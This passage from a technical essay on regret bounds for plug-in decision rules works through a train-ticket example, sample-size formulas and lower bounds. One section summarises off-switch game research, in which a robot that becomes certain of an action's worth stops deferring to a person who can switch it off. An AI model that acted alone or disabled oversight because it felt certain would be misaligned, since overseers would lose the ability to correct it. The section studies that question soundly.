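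With the record of 44, 34 and 22 trips, the assistant undervalues the morning ticket by 0.06, which equals the total variation distance. It overvalues the noon ticket by 0.04 and the evening ticket by 0.02, and values the flexible ticket correctly.

*How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (Lin, 2022) states that the converse also holds. If the estimated mean of every payoff function with values between 0 and 1 is within ε of its true mean, the total variation distance is at most ε. This is because one such function equals 1 on every option whose probability is overestimated and 0 on the rest, and the error in its mean is exactly the total variation distance. Bounding that distance is therefore equivalent to bounding the error for all such payoff functions at once.

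### Why the agent's choice removes a term

Let a* be the truly best action and â the action that the plug-in rule takes. Adding and subtracting the two estimated values splits the regret into three parts:

V(a*) − V(â) = [V(a*) − V̂(a*)] + [V̂(a*) − V̂(â)] + [V̂(â) − V(â)].

The middle part compares two estimated values, and it is zero or negative because the agent took â, and no other action had a higher estimated value. Dropping it therefore cannot make the right-hand side smaller. Each of the other two parts is the error in one action's value, which is at most (R/2) × L1. Together they are at most R × L1, which completes the proof.

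In the record above, a* is the morning ticket and â is the flexible one. The three parts are 0.50 − 0.44 = 0.06, 0.44 − 0.45 = −0.01 and 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. They add up to the regret of 0.05, which is below the inequality's upper bound of 0.12.

The constant in the inequality cannot be made smaller in general. Suppose a person picks heads with probability 0.55, and the agent gets 1 for guessing correctly and 0 otherwise. If the record contains equal numbers of heads and tails and the agent breaks the tie by guessing tails, the L1 distance is 0.10 and the regret is 0.55 − 0.45, also 0.10.

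Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, prove a version that uses only the differences between actions' values. They study software agents that must decide at each step whether to act, look something up or ask the user. If the estimated gap between the best action and every other action is within ε of the true gap, the regret is at most ε. An error that shifts all the actions' values equally adds no regret.

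This lets us reduce R before applying the inequality. Suppose evening trips are worth 10 less to the commuter, whichever ticket the assistant bought. The payoffs then run from −10 to 1, so R rises from 1 to 11 and the bound becomes eleven times larger, even though the assistant's choice and its regret stay the same. Adding 10 to every payoff in the evening column restores R = 1.

### If the agent optimises only approximately

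An agent with a very long list of actions may not find the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose it settles for an action whose estimated value is within η of the highest. The middle part of the sum is then at most η instead of at most zero, so

regret ≤ R × L1 distance + η.

More observations reduce the first term but not the second.

Researchers who solve planning problems by computer call the plug-in rule sample average approximation. Kleywegt and Shapiro show in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* that, with a finite list of actions, the estimation error eventually stops adding to η because there are gaps between the true values. Suppose the assistant accepts a loss of up to 0.05, which makes both the morning and flexible tickets good enough. The next best is the noon ticket, whose regret of 0.20 is 0.15 over the limit. If the assistant's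 error about every ticket is less than 0.075, half of that gap, any ticket that looks within 0.05 of the best is truly within 0.05 of the best. The record of 44, 34 and 22 meets this condition because its largest error is 0.06.

### The guarantee for the train

With three trains, 100 recorded trips and δ = 0.05, the bound over sets of options limits the L1 distance to 0.31. Since R = 1, the assistant's regret is at most about 0.31 with 95% confidence.

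That is a weak guarantee. The worst ticket for this commuter, the evening one, has a regret of only 0.30, so the bound doesn't exclude any ticket. It does tell the assistant something, since for all the assistant knows the commuter might always take the morning train, in which case booking the evening train would lose 1. (The regret it can really expect after 100 trips is much smaller, as a direct calculation shows.)

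The bound on the loss of value is loose partly because it treats every error in p̂ as harmful. If the assistant also records whether the commuter sat by the window or on the aisle, there are six options instead of three, and the bound on the L1 distance rises from 0.31 to 0.38. But no ticket's payoff depends on the seat, so errors in the seat shares cannot affect the decision.

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of the L1 bound for systems that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Ordinary training penalises large errors in things that have no effect on value, even though these errors don't change the plan. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the remedy of weighting each model error by its effect on value. This requires knowing the values, which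 the learner is still working out in reinforcement learning. Voelcker and colleagues report that such methods often do worse in practice than ordinary training, and propose a loss function designed to avoid the problem.

A model that cannot represent everything must get some things wrong, so it matters which things it gets wrong. An agent that estimates by counting doesn't face this trade-off, because its estimate p̂ can match any set of observed shares exactly. It can still get a better guarantee if it knows its payoffs in advance.

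### Bounding the error in each action's value

The estimated value V̂(a) is also the average payoff that action a would have earned on the n recorded occasions. The morning ticket would have earned 1 on 44 of the 100 trips and 0 on the others, so its estimated value is 0.44. An average of independent numbers is exactly what Hoeffding's inequality covers, and the number of options plays no part in it. For a single action and any t > 0,

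Pr(|V̂(a) − V(a)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/R²).

By the union bound, the probability that any of the M estimates is off by t or more is at most 2M·exp(−2nt²/R²). If none is, the same three-part sum shows that the regret is less than 2t. Setting t = ε/2 and solving for n gives a sufficient number of observations for a regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ 2R² ln(2M/δ) / ε².

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives this formula for programs that learn to predict. In this setting, the actions are prediction rules, and the program picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on past examples.

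The constant inside the logarithm can be a little smaller. The best action, a*, doesn't depend on the sample, even though the agent doesn't know which action it is, so it is enough that none of the other M − 1 actions gains ε or more on a* through sampling error. The payoff difference between two actions has a range of at most 2R, so by the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, 2R² ln((M − 1)/δ)/ε² samples are enough.

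The bound through the L1 distance requires

n ≥ 2R² (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

if we round 2^k − 2 up to 2^k. The two formulas differ only in that one contains k ln 2 where the other contains ln(2M). The number of options enters directly, but the number of actions enters only through its logarithm. With k = 1,000, M = 10, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the L1 bound requires about 139,000 observations and the bound over actions about 1,200.

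With 1,200 observations of 1,000 options, the agent may well have seen many options only once or not at all. Its estimate of the choice distribution is poor, and the L1 distance from the true distribution is probably large. But the agent only has to compare ten averages, and errors in hundreds of individual shares mostly cancel out in each average.

| Case (R = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) | Observations required through the L1 distance | Through the actions |
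|---|---|---|
| 3 trains, 4 tickets | 1,015 | 1,015 |
| 1,000 options, 10 actions | 139,000 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 options, 10,000 actions | 139,000 | 2,600 |
| 10,000 products, a window display of ten | 1.39 million | 16,100 |
| 20 options, an action specified by one 64-bit number | 3,400 | 9,600 |

In the fourth case, a display is worth 1 if it contains the product the customer came for, and 0 otherwise. There are about 3 × 10³³ possible displays, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 77, so 16,100 observations are enough. *Optimizing Offer Sets in Sub-Linear Time* (2020) uses this argument for a shop that chooses which products to offer, and finds that the number of observations grows in proportion to the size of the offer times the logarithm of the size of the catalogue. Finding the best display by computer is a separate problem, in which the approximation error η may well matter.

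Both calculations assume that what every action would have earned can be worked out from one recorded choice. This is true for the train, because the assistant knows its payoff table and the commuter's choice doesn't depend on the ticket. Liu and colleagues couldn't do this. To learn what would have happened if an agent had asked instead of acting, they copied the software environment and ran each permitted action separately, which gave 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points. They derive the same kind of guarantee for repeated runs, but note that their experiment doesn't meet its conditions because it ran each action only once. When they repeated the process, the action that came out best changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Some of those changes may have been between nearly equal actions, where choosing the wrong one would lose little value.

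### When the L1 distance is still needed

The bound over actions applies only to a list of actions and payoffs that someone could have written down before seeing the record. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state this condition. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed payoff function and doesn't cover one chosen because of the sample.

Suppose a person picks among 1,000 equally likely options, and the agent has observed 1,200 choices. Someone looks at the record and offers the agent a bet that pays 1 if the next choice is an option that appears in the record at least twice. Those options account for about 70% of the recorded choices, so an agent using the plug-in rule values the bet at 0.70. But they are only about a third of the 1,000 options, and the bet's true expected value is 0.34. If the agent gives up a safe 0.60 to take the bet, its regret is 0.26. The same 1,200 observations would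 be enough to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 if the agent were choosing among ten actions known in advance.

A bound on the L1 distance covers every payoff function with range R, including one that an opponent designs after studying the record. An agent needs this bound if it will use the same model for tasks that nobody has described yet, but not if it can list the tasks beforehand. A thousand listed tasks with ten actions each amount to 10,000 payoff functions, and the table shows that these require only 2,600 observations.

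The other case is a very long list of actions, where the L1 bound requires fewer observations once M exceeds 2^(k−1). That threshold is 4 for three trains and about 524,000 for 20 options. If every payoff is 0 or 1, the list can't usefully be much longer than that, because each action is then just the set of options on which it pays, and there are only 2^k such sets. The union over actions then becomes the union over sets used to derive the L1 bound.

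An action such as a price or a quantity can take infinitely many values, and a union bound over all of them gives no guarantee. One fix is to count only the values a computer can store in 64 bits, so M is at most 2⁶⁴, as in the last row of the table. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention this trick but concede that the resulting figure depends on how the machine represents numbers.

Neither bound helps directly when the person's choice is a continuous quantity, such as the most they would pay, because a sample of exact amounts from a continuous distribution always has an L1 distance of 2 from it. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in cumulative shares, does work here. Suppose a seller knows the maximum price that each of 100 past customers would have paid, all between 0 and 1. The revenue from a price is that price times the share of customers willing to pay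 it. With 95% confidence, the share in the sample is within 0.136 of the true share at every price, so the regret from choosing the price that looks best in the sample is at most 0.27, however many prices are possible. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) uses a related inequality for a planner who allocates items among people. The planner treats the empirical distribution of people's reported valuations as the true one, and recalculates the allocation each time the number of rounds doubles.

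### A rare, very large loss

Both sample sizes grow in proportion to R². If all payoffs double, the agent needs four times as many observations to keep its regret below the same ε. If ε doubles too, only the units have changed, and the agent needs no extra observations. A large R is a real difficulty when one payoff is far larger than the others and the agent seldom sees it.

Kleywegt and Shapiro give an example, shown here with particular numbers. A person makes an ordinary choice 999 times in 1,000 and a rare choice once. The agent can do nothing, which is worth 0. It can act like an insurance seller, gaining 1 from an ordinary choice and losing 1,998 from a rare one. Or it can act like an insurance buyer, losing 2 from an ordinary choice and gaining 999 from a rare one. Both gambles lose 0.999 on average, so doing nothing is best.

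After 100 observations, the record contains no rare choice about 90% of the time. Selling then appears to earn 1 every time, so the plug-in rule sells. If the record does contain a rare choice, buying appears very profitable, so the rule buys. Every possible record of up to 500 choices leads the agent to take one of these two gambles. The error comes from the sample, and the rule's arithmetic is already exact, so a larger computer would not help.

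After a record of 100 ordinary choices, the estimate p̂ has an L1 distance of only 0.002 from the true distribution. But the payoffs run from −1,998 to 999, so their range R is 2,997, and the inequality allows a regret of up to 6.

The bound over actions is very loose in this case because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare options. The bound requires about 86 million observations to guarantee with 95% confidence that the agent avoids both gambles. But the agent chooses correctly as long as the observed share of rare choices is between about 0.05% and 0.2%, which happens about 95% of the time with 12,000 observations. Even 12,000 observations is a lot for a choice among three actions, and an agent whose record has never included the rare choice can't learn how large R is from that record.

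### Estimating whether a person's judgement is reliable

An agent may have to predict how well a person will judge its proposals, as well as what the person will choose for themselves. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch the robot off. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person decide. Its objective is the person's payoff, which is 0 if the action does not go ahead. If the action does go ahead, the payoff is an amount that the person knows but the robot doesn't.

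If the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, because the person lets good actions through and stops bad ones. If the person's decision is unrelated to the action's worth, deferring produces a random mixture of acting and switching off, which cannot be worth more than the better of the two. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether a robot should defer to one depends on how often that person is right.

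*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to five quantities: the probability that the action is good, its average payoff when good and when bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.8, and its payoff is +1 if good and −1 if bad. The person approves 90% of good actions and stops 90% of bad ones.

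| What the robot does | Average payoff if the action is good | If it is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 1 | −1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Defers | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring is best by 0.10, but the robot has to estimate the person's reliability from past decisions. Assume for now that it knows everything except the approval rate for good actions, g. It values deferring at 0.8g − 0.02, which equals the 0.60 from acting alone when g = 0.775. If its estimate of g is below 0.775, it wrongly acts alone and has a regret of 0.10.

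After the robot watches the person decide on 10 good actions, its estimate is too low if the person approved 7 or fewer. Under the binomial distribution, this has a probability of 7.0%. After 50 decisions, the estimate is too low if the person approved 38 or fewer, which has a probability of 0.3%. The average regret is therefore 0.007 after 10 observations and 0.0003 after 50. Hoeffding's inequality gives much looser upper bounds on the two probabilities, 73% and 21%.

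These counts include only good actions, so the robot needs an independent way to know which actions were good. If the person stops an action, nobody sees what effect it would have had. A robot that wrongly decides to act alone also stops receiving the person's decisions, which could correct its estimate.

Errors in the person's stopping rate matter less here because only one action in five is bad. An error of 0.1 in that rate changes the value of deferring by 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the same error in g. With g known to be 0.9, the robot would prefer to act alone only if it estimated the stopping rate to be below 0.40, which is very unlikely when the true rate is 0.90.

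This reverses when the loss from a bad action is larger, for example 10 instead of 1. Acting alone is then worth −1.20, deferring 0.52, and switching off still 0. An error of 0.1 in the stopping rate changes the value of deferring by 0.20. If the robot estimates the rate to be below 0.64, it switches off and gives up 0.52. When the estimate is based on the person's decisions about 10 bad actions, this happens 1.3% of the time. The robot must make about 50 proposals to collect those 10 decisions.

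The person may be relying on an estimate too. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse operator who can oversee a robot's attempt to fetch an item from a high shelf. The attempt is hazardous with probability 0.30, with an expected loss of 840, and otherwise gains 430. Letting the robot proceed therefore gains 49 on average, and the operator would intervene only if the probability of a hazard were above about 0.34. If she had to estimate that probability from 50 similar attempts, 17 or more would be hazardous in 32% of such records, and she would wrongly halt the robot. She would be wrong often because the true probability is close to the threshold, but each mistake would lose only 49 on average, where the payoffs span 1,270. Tong is more concerned with the occasions when the robot can tell that this particular attempt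 is hazardous. If the operator would trust it anyway, asking her does not prevent the stack from falling.

In the calculations above, the robot treated only its estimate of the person's reliability as exact. It stayed uncertain about the action itself, which makes deferring worthwhile. If it rounded its 80% confidence up to certainty, it would value acting alone at 1 and deferring at 0.9, so it would never defer, even if it knew the person's reliability exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the action's worth should defer only to a person who never makes mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar result for a robot that learns a person's tastes from noisy choices, such as between two risotto recipes. Their robot keeps a range of possible utility functions instead of a single best estimate,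 and they find that it must stay somewhat uncertain to leave its off switch alone.

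## How many observations are enough, and how many are necessary?

After 100 recorded trips, the assistant can guarantee with 95% confidence that its regret is at most 0.31. Its average regret is about 0.007. The bound is much larger than the average because it has to hold for every possible commuter and every kind of error in the record, while most errors in this commuter's record are harmless.

### What the plug-in rule loses on average

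The assistant goes wrong mainly by booking the flexible ticket when the observed morning share falls below 0.45, the ticket's value. This happens when 44 or fewer of the 100 trips are morning trips, which has a probability of 0.136. Each such mistake loses 0.05, so together they add 0.0068 to the average regret. The assistant can also book the noon train by mistake, which loses 0.20. That takes at least 46 noon trips, which happens in about one record in 2,000, and it raises the average regret to 0.0069.

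In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) write expected regret in the same form, as the probability of a wrong decision times the loss from it. They consider a clinician who can either monitor a patient or treat the disease aggressively. Aggressive treatment leads to the same outcome whether or not the patient is ill, and it is the better choice if the probability of illness is above a threshold. A clinician who relies on an estimate of that probability makes a mistake only if the estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The flexible ticket in the train example corresponds to aggressive treatment.

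Dominitz and Manski object that conventional hypothesis tests consider only how often errors occur and ignore how much value each one loses. Someone who insisted on an error rate of 5% would reject the assistant's rule after 100 trips, because it buys the wrong ticket in 14% of records. But most of those mistakes lose only 0.05.

The average regret of 0.007 is better compared with a bound on the average than with the 95% bound of 0.31. The expected L1 distance is at most 0.141, so the worst-case inequality implies that the average regret is also at most 0.141. This bound is still about 20 times too high, and the ratio increases as the record grows.

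| Recorded trips | Probability that the morning share is below 0.45 | Average regret | 95% bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.0069 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.069 | 0.0034 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.000035 | 0.10 |

Between 100 and 1,000 trips, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 3 and the average regret by a factor of about 200.

### A fixed margin makes mistakes exponentially rare

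The average regret falls so quickly because this commuter's margin Δ stays at 0.05 no matter how many trips the assistant records. The plug-in rule chooses an inferior action only if sampling error cancels the full gap in value between that action and the best one, and this gap is at least Δ.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this for each of the M − 1 inferior actions, and a union bound gives

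Pr(wrong action) ≤ (M − 1) · exp(−nΔ²/(2R²)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent therefore finds the best action if

n ≥ 2R² ln((M − 1)/δ) / Δ².

This is the earlier formula for a regret below ε, with Δ in place of ε. No action has a regret between 0 and Δ, so an agent whose regret is below Δ has zero regret.

For the commuter, the formula gives 3,276 trips at 95% confidence, but about 270 are enough. Part of the excess arises because the formula uses a range of 2R for the payoff difference between two actions. The payoff difference between the morning and flexible tickets is either 0.55 or −0.45, a range of 1, so for this pair the bound improves to exp(−2nΔ²), or exp(−0.005n). That exponent is almost exactly right, and in the long run every 460 additional trips make the mistake about ten times rarer.

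Only the closest rivals matter much, because the exponent contains the square of the gap. This is also true in bandit problems, where an agent sees only the payoff of the action it tries. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, describes a strategy whose final recommendation has a regret of order exp(−cn/(H ln M)). Here c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior actions, where Δ is each action's gap. For the four tickets, H is 436, and the flexible ticket contributes 400 of that. A bandit agent has to divide its n trials among the tickets, whereas the assistant learns from every trip what all four would have earned.

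### The same result in stochastic optimisation

Researchers who use sample average approximation, the planner's version of the plug-in rule, usually draw their samples from a simulator. Kleywegt and Shapiro prove that the probability of choosing a wrong action falls exponentially as the sample grows, provided that the list of actions is finite and the payoffs are not too prone to extreme values. They also point out that this rate is hard to use in practice because it depends on the gaps between the actions' true values, which nobody knows before solving the problem.

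Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello, in *On Rate of Convergence of Optimal Solutions of Monte Carlo Approximations*, reach the same conclusion for some problems with infinitely many actions. For example, a baker may order any quantity of dough, but loses money on every unsold loaf and misses a profit on every loaf customers wanted after the bread ran out. Expected profit, plotted against the quantity ordered, consists of straight segments that meet at the possible levels of demand. If the best order is at one of these corners and the segments on both sides slope down away from it, small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the best order.

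Researchers cannot calculate the required sample size beforehand, so they check the result afterwards. In *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation*, Khalid and Sturt (2025) study a shop that decides which products to offer. They simulate customers, each with a ranking of the products, and find the selection that earns the most from them. They then use a second simulated sample to estimate how far this selection falls short of the best one.

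The second sample is necessary because the first one tends to give too high an estimate for the action it is used to select. Kleywegt and Shapiro show that the highest estimated value is, on average, at least as high as the true optimal value. After 100 trips, for example, the assistant's estimate for the ticket it picks averages 0.504, while the best ticket is worth 0.500 and the tickets it picks are worth 0.493 on average. A simulator can easily produce a fresh sample, but an agent that watches a real person has to set aside part of its record and learn from the rest.

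### Payoffs that vary little

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs. An agent that also knows their variance can use Bernstein's inequality, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves in detail. Let v be the variance of the payoff difference between the best action and a rival, and let b be the furthest that this difference can fall below its mean. If the gap between the two actions is Δ, the probability that the plug-in rule prefers the rival is at most

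exp(−nΔ² / (2v + 2bΔ/3)).

When the variance v is large, Bernstein's inequality is no better than Hoeffding's. To choose correctly between the morning and flexible tickets with 95% confidence, the commuter's assistant needs 620 trips by Bernstein's inequality and 600 by Hoeffding's. If a more regular commuter takes the morning train 95% of the time and the flexible ticket is worth 0.90, the margin Δ is again 0.05, but the variance is only 0.0475. Bernstein's inequality then lowers the requirement from 600 trips to 152. When v is close to zero, the required number of trips grows like 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ².

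Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's much more for the insurance gambles, one of which occasionally loses 1,998. For 95% confidence that the agent declines both, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample of 86 million observations. Bernstein's gives about 24,000, only twice the number actually needed.

An agent rarely knows the variance, but it can estimate it. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) gives an empirical Bernstein inequality that replaces v with the sample variance, but has slightly larger constants and an extra term proportional to the range. The extra term protects an agent that has not yet seen a rare loss. After 100 ordinary choices, the sample variance of the gamble that resembles selling insurance is zero, but the bound still allows the true average payoff to be 174 below the observed average. The agent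 must know the range to calculate this bound.

### Two people whom no rule can tell apart

These bounds apply to counting, but no other rule could manage with far fewer observations for the people whose choices are hardest to learn. The standard proof compares two people who behave almost alike.

Suppose two people choose between the same two options. One chooses the first option with probability ½ + ε, and the other chooses it with probability ½ − ε. An agent sees n independent choices by one of them, without knowing which person it is, and then bets on that person's next choice. It may use any rule to pick its bet from the choices it has seen. It receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so betting on the less likely option has a regret of 2ε.

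Let A be the set of records after which the rule bets on the second option. Write P₊(A) for the probability of such a record if the agent is watching the first person, and P₋(A) if it is watching the second. Betting on the second option is a mistake for the first person, whose expected regret is 2ε · P₊(A). For the second person, the mistake is to bet on the first option, and the expected regret is 2ε · (1 − P₋(A)). The two add up to

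2ε · (1 − [P₋(A) − P₊(A)]).

The bracketed term is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions of records assign to the same set, so it is at most T, their total variation distance. The sum is therefore at least 2ε(1 − T), and the expected regret is at least ε(1 − T) for at least one of the two people.

It remains to show that T is small. For a single choice, the relative entropy between the two people's distributions is

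2ε · ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)),

which is about 8ε² when ε is small. Relative entropies of independent observations add up, so for the whole record it is about 8nε². By Pinsker's inequality, T is at most the square root of half this amount, or 2ε√n. The larger of the two expected regrets is therefore at least about

ε(1 − 2ε√n).

This expression is largest at ε = 1/(4√n), where it equals 1/(8√n). So for any rule and any n, there is some person for whom the rule's expected regret is roughly 1/(8√n).

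The same calculation shows that with far fewer than 1/ε² observations, the agent can tell the two people apart only slightly better than by tossing a coin. Its two error probabilities, one for each person, add up to at least 1 − 2ε√n after n observations. If n is a hundredth of 1/ε², this lower bound is 0.8, compared with a total of 1 for a coin toss.

With 100 observations, the two probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, and the lower bound on regret is 0.0125. The plug-in rule, which bets on whichever option the person has chosen more often, has an expected regret of 0.0154 for either person if it breaks ties at random. Its worst case over all people who choose between two options is about 0.017, which occurs when the margin is 0.075, and no other rule can have a much lower worst case.

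The train example contains such a pair too. Suppose two commuters never take the evening train. One prefers the morning train to the noon train by 0.525 to 0.475, and the other prefers the noon train by the same amount. The flexible ticket doesn't help the assistant here, because at 0.45 it is worth less than either booking.

*Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (Yang and Yuan, 2026) proves bounds on regret for a broad class of problems in which expected payoff is a linear function of an unknown mean and the observations are normally distributed. The bounds depend on G, a quantity that combines the size of the set of actions with the noise in the observations. With n observations, every rule has a worst-case expected regret of at least about 0.29·G/√n, and counting, the plug-in rule, has at most 2G/√n. Counting's worst-case expected regret is therefore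 at most about seven times that of the best rule, however large n is.

### A fixed person and the hardest person

For one person with a fixed margin, the error falls exponentially as n grows. This is consistent with the lower bound, which falls only like 1/√n, because that bound applies to the hardest person for each n, and that person changes as n grows.

| Observations | Regret on the person with probability 0.525 | Harder person's probability, ½ + 1/(4√n) | Lower bound, 1/(8√n) |
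|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0154 | 0.525 | 0.0125 |
| 400 | 0.0079 | 0.5125 | 0.0063 |
| 1,600 | 0.0011 | 0.5063 | 0.0031 |
| 6,400 | 0.0000016 | 0.5031 | 0.0016 |

After 1,600 observations, the agent has nearly finished learning about a person who chooses one option with probability 0.525, and its regret for that person is well below the lower bound. But a person who chooses it with probability 0.5063 is still hard to distinguish from someone who slightly prefers the other option. Regret eventually falls exponentially for any fixed person, but no single number of observations is enough for everyone.

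Someone who is exactly indifferent causes no regret, since both bets are equally good. Expected regret is largest for people whose margin is of order 1/√n. At smaller margins, mistakes are common but lose little value, and at larger margins they are too rare for the greater loss from each one to make up the difference.

Yang and Yuan arrive at the same distinction by evaluating each rule on a given problem together with its neighbours at a distance of order 1/√n. They find that regret of order 1/√n arises only if the given problem has more than one best action, because the tie then breaks in favour of different actions in different neighbouring problems. In one of their examples, the agent makes several separate yes-or-no decisions, and the regret of the plug-in rule falls exponentially with n if none of them is exactly tied.

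### When the margin varies

Regret can also shrink at rates between these two. Suppose the assistant is choosing only between the morning train and the flexible ticket. The ticket's price changes daily, so its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The assistant makes a mistake only when that value falls between the observed morning share, p̂, and the true share, p. This happens with probability |p̂ − p|, and the average loss when it does is |p̂ − p|/2. The expected regret is therefore (p̂ − p)²/2, which averages p(1 − p)/(2n) over all possible records of n trips. With p = 0.5, this is 0.00125 after 100 trips and a quarter of that after 400.

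Researchers generalise this example with a margin condition, under which the share of occasions with a margin below t is at most a constant times t^α. The changing price corresponds to α = 1. If the estimated value of every action is within e of the truth, the wrong action can be chosen only when the margin is at most 2e, and each such mistake loses at most 2e. The average regret is then at most of order e^(1+α). *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that regret therefore shrinks faster than the estimation error. Without any condition on the margins, α is 0 and the bound on regret shrinks only in proportion to e.

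*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) showed that plug-in rules for sorting cases into two classes can achieve rates faster than 1/n under such a condition. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) found that a plug-in approach can converge faster than methods that fit a model directly to the quality of its decisions. Hu, Kallus and Mao attribute this to a limit on how close any specific problem gets to a tie.

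Average regret can also fall at a rate of 1/n when the agent chooses a continuous quantity. Suppose the assistant must state the probability p of a morning trip, and its loss is the squared difference between the number it states and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a morning trip and 0 otherwise. There is no positive margin, because numbers very close to the best one are almost as good. But an error of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss, and the average regret is p(1 − p)/n. Yang and Yuan obtain this rate when the set of available actions has a curved boundary, and rates as fast as 1/n² when the curvature takes a special form.

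Such fast rates can be lost if payoffs have no upper or lower limit. Yang and Yuan construct cases in which rare, extreme observations raise the worst-case regret of ordinary averaging from order 1/n² to order 1/n. They show that limiting the size of each observation before averaging restores the faster rate. This problem does not arise when a person chooses among finitely many options, each with a finite payoff.

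### Choosing a sample size

The table below compares four sample sizes for R = 1. The first, based on the L1 distance, is enough to keep regret at or below ε for any later task. The second, calculated from 2 ln((M − 1)/δ)/ε², is enough for a list of M actions fixed in advance. The third is enough to find the best action if the margin is at least Δ.

The last column shows how many observations any rule needs to keep regret at or below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for everyone. This number is derived from two people whose margin is just over ε. The majority rule minimizes the larger of their two error probabilities, and for that larger probability to be at most δ, n must be about (z/ε)². Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and 3.09 for δ = 0.001.

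| k | M | ε | δ | Δ | Enough for any task | Enough for M listed actions | Enough if the margin is at least Δ | Needed to cover everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,015 | 819 | 3,276 | 270 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1,015 | 819 | 205 | 270 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1,798 | 1,602 | 401 | 950 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 101,500 | 81,900 | 3,276 | 27,000 |
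| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 139,000 | 1,039 | 260 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 13.9 million | 103,900 | 260 | 27,000 |

If the agent knows that the margin is at least Δ, it can use the smaller of the second and third sample sizes. In the first row, the margin of 0.05 is below the acceptable regret of 0.1, so the agent doesn't need to find the best action and 819 observations are enough. In the last row, a margin of 0.2 reduces the requirement from 103,900 observations to 260. This is fewer than the 27,000 needed to cover everyone because the known margin rules out the people who are hardest to learn about.

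An agent that doesn't know the margin should use the number of observations for its listed actions, or the number for any task if it can't list them, because these guarantees hold whatever the margin is. If the margin is large, the agent will do much better than the guarantee but may not be able to tell. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls the regret of a final choice an "unverifiable" measure because an algorithm can perform well without being able to confirm it.

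The table assumes a margin known independently of the record, so it is not reliable for a margin estimated from the record. A record of 53, 29 and 18 trips gives an estimated margin of 0.08, while one of 44, 34 and 22 gives 0.01 in favour of the wrong ticket.

The agent can instead calculate a guarantee from the lead in its record, which is the estimated value of the action it takes minus that of the runner-up. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated value is within half of

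w = R · √(2 ln(2M/δ)/n)

of the true value. The regret is then at most w minus the lead, and it is zero if the lead exceeds w. For 100 trips, four tickets and 95% confidence, w is 0.32, so a lead of 0.08 guarantees a regret of at most 0.24. After 5,000 trips w is 0.045, and a typical lead of 0.05 is just enough to confirm that the morning ticket is best. The agent has to fix the number of trips in advance, or use a bound that allows for repeated checks.

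## Does it matter whether the agent copies the person or optimises against the model?

So far the agent has used p̂ to prepare for a choice that the person would make, but people also hand over the choice itself. The commuter may tell the assistant to pick a train each day, and then board that one. The assistant can copy the commuter by drawing a train at random from p̂, or optimise by taking the train it estimates to be best. A third method, quantilizing, lies between the two. All three can start from the same 100 recorded trips, but errors in that data affect them very differently.

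### Copying loses nothing on average

An agent that copies the commuter by drawing a train from p̂ is picking one of the recorded trips at random and repeating it. Each recorded trip was a draw from p, so the agent's choice also follows p when we average over all possible records. If option x is worth v(x), the commuter gets Σ p(x)·v(x) on average and the agent gets Σ p̂(x)·v(x). Because p̂ is unbiased, the agent's value averaged over all possible records equals the commuter's. This is true for every v, and the agent doesn't need to know v.

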